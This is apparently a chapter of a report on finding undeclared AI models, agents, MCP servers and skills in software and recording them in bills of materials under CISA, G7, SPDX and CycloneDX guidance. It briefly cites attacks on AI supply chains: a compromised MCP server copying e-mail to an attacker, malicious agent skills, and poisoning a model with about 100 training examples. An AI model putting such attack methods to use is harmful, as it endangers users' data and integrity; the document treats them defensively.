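Agents are in one respect easier to find than models, because coding tools read their configuration from files with fixed names in fixed places. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,901 active open-source projects for the configuration files of six coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and found at least one in 10,944 projects (27%). Most of these projects had context files, which contain written instructions for an agent. Only 584 had MCP configurations and 498 had hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in an agent's work. Both matter more for security than context files because they can start programs.

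The search uses 358 rules about where each tool looks for its configuration. Cursor, for example, reads files ending in `.mdc` in the folder `.cursor/rules` but ignores a README there. In the team's evaluation, an estimated 99.87% of the files the rules flagged were real configuration files, with a margin of error extending down to 94.4%. The team also checked full file lists for configuration the rules had missed. In 100 projects with known configuration, the rules had found 383 of 386 items. Of 200 projects that seemed to have no configuration, one did have some. Based on that sample, the rules could have missed configuration in up to 833 of all 29,955 such projects.

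These figures are better than those for most detection methods, but no independent person labeled the files. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 judged them using explanations that came with the rules, and the team had developed the rules with Claude Code. Baltes and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) similarly wrote a second program to check their scanner's findings in *Scanning the Harness*, a study of 3,171 repositories that contained agent tooling. Both programs treated blanket permission to use `find`, a command for locating files, as permission to run anything, because `find` can start other programs. But Claude Code still asks for approval before `find` is used that way. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings on which the two programs had agreed. The team did not measure how much the scanner missed.

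The same scan found that 260 (24.5%) of the 1,063 agent setups with MCP configuration named a package to run but not its version. Such an entry works like a dependency with no version constraint, except that no lock file in the project covers it.

It can also be hard to tell what a configured server is. Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Eco*, read 9,200 server entries from configuration files in public repositories and matched 5,975 of them to a known server project. An inventory would list the remaining 35% by name and launch command, without identifying the program. Nobody has yet evaluated how accurate the matches are. Searching for keywords is even less reliable than reading configuration files. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (2026) started with 3,058 candidate repositories from a keyword search and discarded 660 because they contained no working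 MCP parts.

According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), an agent's configuration file in a repository indicates that someone set the agent up there at least once. The file does not prove that anyone still uses the agent. Some of these files also list the actions an agent may take without asking, which is information that neither a package list nor a weights file can provide.

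Repositories contain only what developers commit. Editor extensions and personal MCP settings are on developers' own machines, so finding them requires checking each machine's list of extensions, the configuration files in the user's home folder, the caches of tools such as uvx, and running programs. At FutureSearch, such an inventory could have found the old MCP server that Cursor kept starting.

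An inventory of machines misses agents on personal laptops and in rented development environments that exist for only an afternoon. An extension's name may not suggest AI, and an extension approved as a spelling checker may later gain an agent. The list of places to look also goes out of date, so the AgentTorrent team checks 438 pages of vendors' documentation for changes every week. There seems to be no independent test of how many agents such inventories miss on real machines. The AgentTorrent figures come from public repositories, so they cannot show this.

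### Recognising model files

A scanner can also search a disk or container image for model weights. A file's extension is a first clue, but its opening bytes are better evidence. Files in GGUF, a common format for running language models on ordinary computers, begin with the letters GGUF, so renaming one does not hide it. A safetensors file, another common type, starts with the length of its header, which lists the blocks of numbers in the file and their sizes. Many PyTorch files are harder to recognise because they are ZIP archives, a format also used by many files unrelated to AI.

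This method finds weights however they arrived, including the cached model that `mood` uses and a model that a supplier copied into a container. It cannot find hosted models, or weights that developers have encrypted or built into the program. File size is not a reliable way to identify a model, since a small classifier may take up less space than a photograph.

A scanner can identify an exact copy of a published model by comparing the file's checksum with the published model's. If the copy has been altered, the scanner can report only that a model is present. As with machine inventories, there seems to be no independent test of how many models file scanners find and miss across ordinary servers and containers.

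### Compiled programs and mobile apps

People who buy software rarely receive its source code, but they can take the finished program apart and look for readable names, web addresses and model files. Researchers have done this mostly with Android apps, which come as archives containing code, compiled libraries and other files.

An early tool, AI Discriminator, matched the contents of apps against a list of keywords. It classified 56,682 of 7,259,232 apps (less than 1%) as using AI. The list could not include packages that did not yet exist, and the tool missed apps that called hosted models directly.

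*LLMAID* (Liu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the keyword list with a language model. The tool extracts package and function names, web addresses and model files from an app and removes those already known to be irrelevant. It then uses GPT-3.5-turbo to identify what each remaining item does and whether that counts as AI. For example, the model can identify `nlp.WordPieceModelPB` as related to splitting text for a language model, even if no keyword list contains that name.

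To test the tool, two researchers labelled 49,371 components from 382 apps by hand. Of the components the tool flagged, 98% were AI, and it flagged 93% of the AI components. In a second test, on 3,819 apps published from 2019 to 2023, the figures were 97% and 91%. The tool found AI in 1,366 of these apps, while AI Discriminator found it in 603. The researchers checked 86 of the apps that only the new tool had flagged and confirmed 83. (The paper calls the increase 242%, but the counts give about 127%.)

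Because researchers labelled the components by hand, this is one of the better tests of any method, but it has two limits for finding undeclared AI. First, they labelled only the components that the tool extracted. Many developers scramble the names in their apps to protect the code, and in the median app of the first dataset, about 12% of Java file names and 20% of folder names were unreadable. The test does not count AI hidden in this way as a miss.

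Second, the sample of 3,819 apps included only those whose app store descriptions suggested that they used AI. This is a fair way to compare two tools, but it leaves out apps that don't mention their AI. Even in this sample, the tool found AI in only 36% of apps. Some descriptions were probably exaggerated. Other apps may send requests to the developer's own server, which passes them to a model, and from inside the app this looks like any other web request.

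Of the 11,081 AI components that the tool found, only 120 were web requests, while 644 were model files and more than 10,000 were packages and functions. Some developers had placed their calls to OpenAI in compiled libraries, which the older tool's rules did not cover. The share of web requests may well have grown since 2023, as more apps have added hosted language models. The survey *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (2026) warns that such features bring vulnerabilities that traditional app analysis was not designed to detect. The accuracy Liu and colleagues measured may therefore not hold for current apps.

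### Watching network traffic

Monitoring network traffic can reveal a hosted model that leaves no useful trace in the code. If the association's settings file pointed `drafting_url` at OpenAI, a search of the source code would find only the name of the setting. Network monitoring would show the server connecting to OpenAI whenever a letter came in. Encryption normally hides the contents of the request, including the name of the model, but usually not the name of the destination.

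The destination of a request doesn't always show which program is using a model, though. The association might send all its requests through a gateway such as LiteLLM's proxy, which forwards them to many suppliers. A monitor beside the letter program would then record only an internal address, while one on the far side of the gateway would record a connection to an AI company but not which program caused it. If the association buys a product, the vendor's own servers may contact the model, and the association would see only traffic to a vendor it already knew about.

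Traffic monitoring can also miss a model if the monitoring starts after the model has been downloaded. When the letter program first downloads its model for `mood`, the connection to Hugging Face is visible, but afterwards the program reads the weights from its cache and may make no further connection. An organisation can decrypt its own traffic to read the model names in requests, but this also exposes the tenants' letters to whoever runs the monitor. Nobody seems to have independently tested how well traffic monitoring finds undeclared models.

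### Recording what loads at run time

A setting such as `topic_model` has a definite value once the program is running, so a recorder can identify the model the program loads, which a code search often cannot do. The recorder can use a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever the program calls a certain function, such as the one that loads a model. It can also watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or start a connection. For the letter program, a hook could record the names of both downloaded models. System calls would show a connection to the drafting service, but not whether a language model produced the response.

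*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder of this kind, built for secure research environments. The recorder lists the installed packages before a job starts, intercepts the loading of packages and models while the job runs, and stores details such as each model's checksum in an AIBOM. From a controlled trial with a model that predicts cancer outcomes and further tests, the paper reports 98.7% fidelity when other sites rebuilt the software environment, and says that 96.2% of the matches between components and known vulnerabilities were correct. Neither figure measures the share of loaded models that the recorder caught. To measure that, someone would have to put known models into a program, load them in different ways and count how many appeared in the record.

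Tracing system calls slows a program down, though not always by much. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) describes a scanner that traces a model file as it loads and runs. On a laptop, setup took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds, and tracing added at most 3.2 seconds. Larger models needed more tracing while loading, because the program read more from the disk, but not while running, because the arithmetic makes no system calls. A system call recorder should therefore be in place before the model loads, since a model already in memory can keep working while making few system calls. The researchers built their tool to check files, and they say that monitoring live systems would need a lighter method of tracing.

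Some run-time tools assume that the AI is already known. The tracer in *In-IDE Toolkit for Developers of AI-Based Features* (2026) shows developers each step an agent takes, but it switches on only in projects that depend on LangChain or LangGraph, two agent frameworks. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose checking running code and weights against signed records, which could reveal that someone had swapped a known model for another. They compare their design with existing formats but do not test whether it finds undeclared models.

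Any recorder also captures only what happens while it is on. The association's rent program sends its letters once a year, so a month of recording would probably miss the models the program uses.

### How well AIBOM generators find AI

Many programs that generate AIBOMs start from a model that somebody has already identified, rather than finding the AI themselves. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) explains that the generator from OWASP, a software-security organisation, takes a Hugging Face model's name or address as input. The generator then collects what Hugging Face has published about that model. It would have no input for the letter program until someone had traced the names.

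*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of the same name for industrial teams that draws on more sources. The tool is built on MLflow, a platform where developers record how they trained their models. Separate modules collect facts from MLflow, GitHub, Hugging Face and the dataset site Kaggle, and if one source has no value for a field, the program tries the next. A language model writes the descriptive fields from the code and documentation.

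The team tried AIGen on eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields it produced. They judged 59% perfect and another 32% good, meaning only minor details were missing. Facts taken directly from MLflow were the most reliable, while the language model sometimes invented details or lost track of long files. The team first had to add MLflow to each project's training scripts, and developers who do that already know they have a model. The ratings measure how well AIGen describes a model, and the study did not count any models it left out.

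Generators that scan code come closer to finding unlisted models and agents, but their results are hard to compare. *AgentFlow* reports running two of them on the same 100 agent programs. Trusera's tool produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages. Cisco's produced 141 components and 22 relationships, mainly links between agents and models. Trusera's list is longer but not necessarily better, because it includes none of the agents that these programs exist to run. *AgentFlow* also compares both tools with its own, on the kinds of component that its own tool was designed to record.

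Settling such comparisons requires programs whose contents people have checked by hand. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) finds that only a limited number of projects have manually validated reference data, and that the larger collections come from automated procedures. If one automated tool's output is used as the reference for testing another, both may miss the same models. An organisation could test scanners on a project with known contents, like the letter program with a copied weights file and an MCP entry added.

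## Recording AI components in a bill of materials

Finding an AI component helps other people only if somebody records it in a form they can use. The housing association's repairs program contains a language model from mini-summary, a package that came in through text-tidy. Suppose mini-summary's maintainers warn that, in versions before 1.3, the model sometimes copies details from one tenant's message into the summary of another's. A staff member opens the repairs program's SBOM to find out whether the association is affected.

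If mini-summary appears in the software bill of materials (SBOM), staff can use the version number to check whether the warning applies. They can use the dependency path through text-tidy and mail-intake to see which maintainers could update or remove the package, and they can direct questions to the named producer. To estimate how many tenants the fault affects, staff also need to know that the package contains a model and that the model receives whole messages. They need the SBOM's date as well, because an SBOM from December would predate the model.

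If mini-summary does not appear in an SBOM, staff can only conclude that the software does not contain it if the SBOM's author set out to list everything. The first official baseline for SBOMs did not call for a complete list, but the current one does, with exceptions that matter for AI.

### The official baseline from 2021 to 2026

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the first minimum elements for an SBOM in July 2021. They included seven data fields: the supplier's name, the component's name, version and other identifiers, its dependency relationships, the SBOM's author and a timestamp. According to CISA, they covered only top-level dependencies, which reflected what SBOM tools could do at the time. An SBOM for the association's rent program could therefore have listed rent-sheets, letter-maker and post-room, omitted both AI packages and still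 met the minimum.

CISA and its partners replaced this document on 29 July 2026. The new version has 17 data fields, up from seven, and creates no legal duty, according to TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*. The new fields include each component's checksum and licence, the author's digital signature, and the tool that produced the SBOM. Another new field, the generation context, records whether the author made the SBOM before, during or after the build, so a reader can tell a list based on source code from one based on the finished program.

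Under the new rule on coverage, an SBOM should list every component of the software, including transitive dependencies. CISA explains in its summary of changes that this full listing replaces a fixed depth, so an author cannot stop at the second or fifth level and call the SBOM complete. A supplier might misread the rule's wording, "There is no minimum depth", as permission to stop after one level. CISA's aim is that, when a new vulnerability comes to light, customers can rule it out by checking that the faulty component is absent from their SBOM.

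This gives the association's staff what they need for AI packages. Model-gateway and tiny-classify are both ordinary transitive dependencies, so they need entries. If a program contains two versions of a package and their details differ, each version needs its own entry. An SBOM can also link to a component's separate SBOM, but only if the reader can access that SBOM.

The guidance makes an exception for files that are not code, so a supplier could follow it and still leave out a model's weights, without warning customers that the product may contain weights that aren't listed. Configuration files that affect security are optional, including an agent's settings file, which can name the MCP servers to start.

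The rule on dependency relationships is also unclear for some AI. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. This clearly fits proof-reader and model-gateway. It fits less well when a program can run with its AI feature switched off, although the coverage rule still requires an entry for the AI package because it is part of the software. The definition seems to cover a hosted model, since a feature that drafts letters cannot work without it. But the explanation below the definition describes one component including another, which does not fit a hosted model because the customer has no copy of it. An author who lists the hosted model anyway gives the reader more information.

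Developers sometimes copy code from another project instead of installing it as a package. CISA recommends treating copied code as a separate version of the original project, with its own name and a dependency relationship. If someone copied a model-loading function into the repairs program, an SBOM prepared this way would show where the function came from.

### Unknown and withheld information

The 2021 baseline used the term "known unknowns" for gaps that an SBOM's author disclosed. The 2026 version distinguishes information the author doesn't know from information the author is withholding. Authors who withhold security-related details should give readers a way to ask about them. Customers may consider an SBOM incomplete if the author withholds essential data.

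Pressing a supplier for withheld information may work, but if the supplier doesn't have the information, the customer has to ask someone further up the supply chain or decide without it.

Several of the rules about gaps are likely to apply to models. If a producer gives no version, the author should mark it as unknown. The author should also mark the checksum as unknown if they cannot obtain the file, as with a hosted model. If nobody can tell who produced a component, the author should state that its provenance is unknown. These entries are more useful than blanks, which could also mean that the author forgot the field or that the tool didn't support it.

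CISA applies all 17 fields to AI but adds no AI-specific ones, so an entry for mini-summary can be complete without listing its model. CISA refers readers to a separate G7 list for further information about AI.

### The G7's "SBOM for AI"

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its minimum elements for a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI in May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven member countries wrote the guidance with the European Commission. It is meant to supplement an ordinary SBOM, and it groups its elements into seven clusters.

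| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole, including its components, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, production and limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | The source, content, sensitivity and licence of data |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
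| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Eight of the 13 model fields resemble those for a package: name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, licence, checksum and checksum algorithm. The G7's example of a checksum is "the hash of the weights or model file", so a weights file belongs in the record. The producer field can hold several names, because one company may train a model and another fine-tune it.

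The other five fields cover a description, the model's properties (such as its size and architecture), its inputs and outputs, its training, and links to further documents. Model lineage goes in the description, with capabilities and limitations, which makes it harder to search. If a widely used model turned out to have a hidden fault, an organisation would want a list of every product with a model derived from it, and a program would have to extract the lineage from prose to produce that list. Lineage could also go in the G7's metadata cluster, which defines a dependency relationship to include software derived from other software. But CISA's July definition covers only what a component needs to operate.

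Hosted models fit more easily in an AI bill of materials than in an ordinary SBOM. The data flow field can include the external services a system calls, and the data usage field can link to an explanation of whether a supplier uses customers' data to improve its model. An organisation that discovered an AI feature it had not chosen would probably want that information early.

The G7 document describes the elements as suggestions that create no requirements or standards. In its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says it expects the list to change as the technology does.

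### The missing field for autonomy

The working group considered a field for how much an AI system decides on its own but left it out. In the discussion section of the G7 document, the group acknowledges that such a field could help people assess the damage from a compromised system, especially an agent. The one reason it gives for the omission is that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy differently, including through safety requirements.

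The 13 model fields for the repairs program could have had the same answers in January, when nothing called the model, and in July, when it could close requests. The new MCP server would have appeared among the system's components, and a careful author would have added its connection to the database under data flow. But no field records whether the model can close a request without anyone's approval, so the reader would still have had to work that out.

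To judge an agent's risk, a reader needs to know which actions it can take and which of them require a person's consent. A single autonomy rating would have provided only part of this information. An agent that acts without asking may only be able to read a calendar. An agent that asks before every action may be using an administrator's account, so one careless approval could do great harm.

### The case for a shorter list

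A month after the G7 published its list, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argued in *Driving AI Transparency* that the list could not serve as a minimum that every record has to meet. They objected that the elements are not mandatory, that several are too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently, and that too few people outside government helped to write them. They wrote for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, and Friedman had earlier led the US government's work on SBOMs.

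The first objection is weaker than it looks, because CISA's July baseline creates no requirements either. A voluntary document can still define what a complete record must contain. The G7 document makes this difficult because many of its elements are vague. Under "security controls", one supplier might write "encryption and access controls" and another might link to forty pages of policy. Both would have filled in the field, but a program couldn't compare their answers.

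The Institute's alternative lists 21 fields in draft legal language that would require an official to consider them. Nine concern models: name, identifiers, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence, a checksum or similar reference, and supporting documents. This list gives lineage its own field. It also separates supplier from origin, so a record can distinguish the cloud company that provides a model from the laboratory that trained it.

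The other 12 fields concern datasets. Eight cover basic facts, such as a dataset's name, version, licence and sensitivity. The remaining four cover the data's underlying sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history. The memo warns that these four need more work before people can record them consistently. For example, modern datasets often combine material from many countries, so a single country of origin may be wrong or meaningless.

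Comparing 21 fields with the G7's 50 exaggerates the difference. (Friedman and Leiserson count 48, but the elements in the G7's clusters add up to 50.) Ten of the G7's elements describe the record itself, and the Institute would leave most of that information to an ordinary SBOM. The Institute also expects the SBOM to list the software that runs an agent and connects it to tools.

Friedman and Leiserson would choose fields that suppliers can fill in, that help with security, and that are consistent across records. This consistency should make automatic searches possible. For example, if a maker withdraws a model, a customer with 200 products could search their records for the model's identifier, but would gain little from 200 differently worded descriptions of security controls.

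The case for the longer list is that identity and origin don't explain what a model does in a product. From the 21 fields, the housing association could learn exactly which model was in its repairs program without learning that the program sent tenants' letters to it. The G7's fields for data flow, data usage and intended application cover this directly. Free text is hard for a program to compare, but a person who has just learned that a product contains AI can read it. The Institute deliberately limited its set to supply chain threats, leaving out matters such as whether a use is appropriate.

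For AI that nobody decided to deploy, it works best to require the short set for every component and add the longer questions for any component that handles personal data or can make changes. A small spelling model would then not need a lengthy questionnaire. Neither list includes the permissions of an agent's tools, so an organisation would have to add those itself.

### Models in SPDX and CycloneDX

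The G7 and the Institute describe what a record should contain. A data format determines how to write the record so that software can read it, and CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. CycloneDX has supported information about AI since version 1.5 in June 2023. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7 as an international standard. SPDX, a project of the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI and datasets in version 3.0.

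| What to record | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | An AI package with fields for its type, training and limitations | A component of the type "machine-learning-model", with an optional model card |
| Hosted model | No separate class for services | A service with its web address |
| Training data | A dataset package, linked to the model as "trained on" | A data component or an entry in the model card |
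| Earlier model | An "ancestor of" relationship | An ancestor in the component's pedigree |
| Autonomy | Yes, no or no assertion | No dedicated field |
| Incomplete list | A relationship marked as incomplete | A statement that part of the list is incomplete or unknown |

In SPDX, models, datasets and packages are separate entries connected by named relationships. This helps answer questions that involve several entries, such as which products contain a model trained on a certain dataset. SPDX can also mark a dependency as optional, which helps when recording AI that is off by default. CycloneDX keeps more of a model's information in its own entry, in a model card that can describe the model's task, inputs, outputs and limitations. People can read the entry without following links, but entries for two models trained on the same data may repeat the same details.

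CycloneDX has an advantage for hosted models. Its service entries describe external interfaces that the software may call, including their addresses and how they handle authentication, according to CycloneDX's *Specification Overview*. The association could record a letter-drafting service this way even though it has no model file. An author could describe the hosted model as an AI package in SPDX 3.0, but would have to explain that the customer never received it.

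SPDX has a field that the G7 left out, where an author can state whether an AI system acts or decides without human involvement. The only possible answers are yes, no and no assertion, so the field cannot distinguish an agent that sorts messages from one that deletes them. "No assertion" also fits CISA's rule on gaps poorly, since a reader can't tell whether the author doesn't know or won't say. An author can add a comment to follow the rule.

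Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, which its developers announced for autumn 2026, also lets a record describe an agent's declared behaviour, including the tools it may call and the points at which a person must approve an action. The record can separately describe observed behaviour, which is what someone has found the delivered system to do. Each statement includes its evidence and the name of whoever made it, so a vendor and an independent auditor can disagree in the same document. If the record for the repairs program had declared that the AI only writes summaries, an observation that it closed requests would have contradicted that declaration.

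### Inventories for agents and skills

An agent's behaviour depends on its model and packages, its instructions, anything it remembers from earlier sessions and the tools it can use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) proposes an "Agent Bill of Materials" that covers all of these.

The record's required fields include the model's name and version. They also include a checksum and a source for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The checksum lets a reader detect a change to the prompt without seeing its text. For each MCP server, the record can include its version, checksum, permissions and the date of its last security review. In Chu's example, a file-management server is allowed to read one folder and write to another. A permissions entry like this would have shown that the association's new tool could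 close repair requests.

Chu argues that without such a record, certain attacks through MCP servers would be impossible to detect by structural means. In Chu's example, a compromised server for the e-mail service Postmark secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. A recorded checksum could have revealed that the server's code had changed. But legitimate updates also change the checksum, and a server for sending e-mail needs permission to send e-mail even when it isn't compromised, so someone would still have had to examine the new version.

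Chu released a schema for these records and a program that checks whether a record follows it. No tool yet generates the records automatically, so they depend on someone knowing what an agent uses.

An inventory can also miss an agent's skills, which are add-ons that teach the agent how to do particular jobs. In Claude Code, a skill is usually a folder of written instructions, which may include shell commands. *@skills* (2026) explains that an agent gains a skill when somebody copies it into a certain folder, such as `.claude/skills/`. An ordinary SBOM might omit a skill because it is text, even though an agent may follow that text as instructions.

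The products also group these parts differently. In Claude Code, a plugin can contain skills, MCP servers and hooks. The Codex application lists plugins, skills and MCP servers separately, though a plugin there can also contain skills. Cursor has seven categories at the same level. An inventory that counts plugins might therefore record one item in Claude Code where another tool would list six. If each skill and server is recorded separately, with the plugin that contains it, the results can be compared.

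Tools that use the same format still record AI components differently. Firmis' vendor documentation, *CycloneDX BOM Reference*, puts agent plugins in the components list as libraries and MCP servers in the same list as services. CycloneDX also has a separate list for services, so a program that searched only that list would miss the MCP servers.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a program that produces a skill inventory in CycloneDX format and a lock file. The lock file records each skill's chosen version, trust score and security analysis result. In a test on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, the analysis raised no false alarms, but its reported scores imply that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones. A skill with a clean result could therefore still be harmful. The test didn't measure whether the program would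 find every skill on a developer's machine.

### Signed links between data, code and weights

Anyone can write in an AIBOM that a model came from a certain dataset. TAIBOM, the framework by Safronov and colleagues, uses digital signatures to make such statements harder to alter. Its records form a chain that follows the production of a model:

1. Each training dataset gets a record with its source, licence and checksum, and a "data pack" groups the datasets that developers used together.
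2. The training code gets its own record, linked to an SBOM.
3. A record of the training run links the data pack and the code to the weights they produced.
4. The record of the finished system links the weights and settings to the code that runs the model.

The people responsible sign each record. If a dataset turns out to contain malicious examples, an investigator can follow the links forwards to every model trained on it. The same method works for a vulnerable library in the training code. An ordinary SBOM for the finished product might omit that library because it is not part of the product.

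Safronov and colleagues criticise SPDX and CycloneDX for lacking these verified links. Their comparison is partly out of date for SPDX, because the dataset fields they describe belong to version 2, and version 3 has dataset entries and a "trained on" relationship. The criticism about proof still applies, because a relationship in an SPDX file is only as reliable as the person who wrote it.

But signatures don't fully solve that problem. A valid signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have listed the wrong dataset or lied. In LiteLLM's October release, for example, the company's own system signed the malicious version. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean secure, and that their method assumes honest data providers and safe signing keys. They have not yet worked out how to withdraw trust from everything that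 depends on a bad component.

Computing a checksum for petabytes of data takes a long time, so the paper suggests signing a sample of the blocks. A change outside the sample would go unnoticed. This could matter in a deliberate attack. Chu cites an experiment in which as few as 100 malicious training examples let attackers manipulate a model's answers.

### A record for a help-desk product

Suppose the housing association buys Frontcounter, an invented help-desk product. Frontcounter uses a hosted model to draft replies and a local embedding model to find similar past tickets. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An MCP server lets the hosted model work with the ticket database. The vendor compiles this record for version 4.2 on 2 November 2026, after the build, alongside an ordinary SBOM.

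| Field | plainreply-large | near-match | ticket-tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Hosted model | Local embedding model | MCP server |
| Purpose | Drafts replies and requests changes to tickets | Finds similar tickets | Carries out changes to tickets |
| Version | Unknown: the service gives only a name | 1.2 | 3.0.4 |
| Maker | Plainreply | Unknown: an anonymous account published it | Frontcounter's vendor |
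| Obtained from | A cloud reseller | A public model registry | Frontcounter's vendor |
| Checksum | Unknown: the vendor has no copy of the weights | 7be1… | 40ac… |
| Earlier models | Unknown: Plainreply does not disclose them | Unknown: the model card names none | Does not apply |
| Training data | Unknown: Plainreply does not disclose it | Two named datasets; the rest unknown | Does not apply |
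| Data received | Full tickets; unknown how long the reseller keeps them | Full tickets, on the customer's server | Ticket numbers and requested changes |
| System prompt | Withheld: a trade secret, with checksum 91d0… | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Can change | Tickets, through ticket-tools | Nothing | Ticket text and status |
| Human approval | See ticket-tools | Does not apply | Unknown: each customer chooses |

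The record has ten gaps, and different people could fill them. The association can fill one immediately by looking up its own setting for human approval. The reseller should know how long it keeps tickets and may be able to provide a version number. Only the vendor can release the system prompt, but the association can use the checksum to see whether the prompt has changed in a later release.

The vendor correctly marks the training data as "unknown" even though Plainreply knows what data it used, because CISA's distinction between "unknown" and "withheld" depends on what the record's author knows. If Plainreply compiled its own record, it would mark the same gap as "withheld". Such gaps will be common, since Friedman and Leiserson report that many of the largest commercial suppliers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would still keep these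 fields and state the gap, partly in the hope that customers will start to press for answers.

The record is more useful for some problems than others. If the registry announces that someone tampered with near-match 1.2, the association can compare checksums and find out in a minute whether it has the bad file. If Plainreply announces a fault in one version of its model, the association can't tell from the record whether it was affected and has to ask the vendor, which may have to ask the reseller. If tickets start closing by mistake, staff can see that ticket-tools is the part that can close them and turn it off while keeping the drafted replies.

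The rows for permissions and human approval go beyond both CISA's baseline and the Institute's 21 fields. The remaining gaps are ones the vendor knew about. An AI component that the vendor never found would have no column, and checking for such components requires evidence from outside the record.

### Changes that leave the record as it was

On 9 November, Plainreply replaces the model behind the name plainreply-large with a newer one. The address, the client library and the access key stay the same. Every entry in the vendor's record of 2 November is still correct, including the one that lists the version as unknown. But the new model more readily treats similar tickets as duplicates, and it closes requests that the old one would have left open.

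CISA expects a new SBOM for each release and a revised one when the author learns something new about a component. Frontcounter has had no release, and the vendor may not know about the change. The guidance acknowledges a related problem with cloud software, which can change so often that issuing a new SBOM each time would overwhelm both supplier and customer. It suggests that customers could retrieve snapshots automatically instead, but a snapshot of Frontcounter would show only the same model name.

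A supplier can reduce the problem by offering model names that each refer to one fixed version. Chu proposes a certificate in which the supplier confirms that a name belongs to a particular version of its service, much as a website's certificate links its name to a cryptographic key. Customers would have to trust the supplier, because they could not check the weights themselves. The association could also send the same 50 test tickets every week and compare the results. A sudden shift would justify asking the vendor what had changed. However, hosted models can vary their answers without any update, and the 50 tickets might not include the kind that a new model gets wrong.

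Agents change in ways that are even harder to list. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a system may create an agent for one task, let it act with someone's authority, connect it to outside tools and delete it when the task is finished. An AIBOM could list the software that creates such agents and the tools available to them, but the association would need a log from the time an agent ran to find out what it did.

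## Checking whether the record is complete and names a model's ancestors

An AIBOM may list a model but give few details about it, and anyone with the file can check how much it includes. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Alabama published such a check of almost 100,000 records for models on Hugging Face. Every record was valid, but none had an entry for the model's intended use.

### Scoring 97,940 records

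*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 public models that had more than 100 downloads, out of 2,942,466. That is about 3% of the total, but most of the excluded models are hardly used. About 84% of the models examined generate text. The researchers ran OWASP's generator on each of the 97,940 models, which produced an AIBOM in CycloneDX format and a completeness score out of 100.

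The generator sorts the fields it looks for into five categories and gives each category a maximum number of points. To score a category, it divides the number of fields present by the number expected and multiplies the result by the maximum. The averages in the study were:

| Category | Maximum points | Average completeness | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
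| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

The mean score in the study was 54.31 rather than 57.0 because the generator also deducts a penalty for missing fields. It takes off 5% if five or more fields it treats as important are missing, and 10% or 20% if several critical fields are missing. A 5% deduction would bring 57.0 down to 54.2, and the small remaining difference would fit if roughly one record in twenty had escaped the penalty. The lowest score that Erfan and colleagues report, 46.6, also points to a 5% deduction, because a record with the worst result in every category would have 49.1 points before the penalty.

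The scale has a high floor, so a mean of 54 doesn't mean that the average model is about half documented. The worst results in the study for the categories other than the model card add up to 47.3 points, so a record with no model card information would still score about 45 after the penalty. The model card category covers training data, limitations and risks, and the average model earned fewer than 6 of its 30 points.

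The required fields received full marks because they describe the record itself. They give the format's name and version, and the record's serial number and version number. The generator can fill these in without any information about the model. The researchers also discarded any file that a program could not read, so a low score for the required fields was unlikely.

A valid record can be nearly empty because validation checks that a file follows the rules of its format, and those rules make most facts about a model optional. An AIBOM for mini-summary, the model in the housing association's repairs program, could pass with just a name, a version number and placeholder text for a description. The counts for individual fields suggest that many real records contain little more.

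| Field | Records with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description, including placeholder text | Nearly all | 99.99% |
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.74% |
| Safety risks | 9,555 | 9.76% |
| Description with real content | 211 | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |
| Autonomy type | 0 | 0% |

The two rows for descriptions show that a field can be filled in without being informative. A program that checked only for text would have passed almost every record, but only about one in 460 had an informative description.

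### Missing from the page or missed by the generator

A field may be blank because the publisher never provided the information or because the generator missed it on the model's page. When a field is blank in all 97,940 records, the generator is the more likely cause, because publishers rarely all omit the same information.

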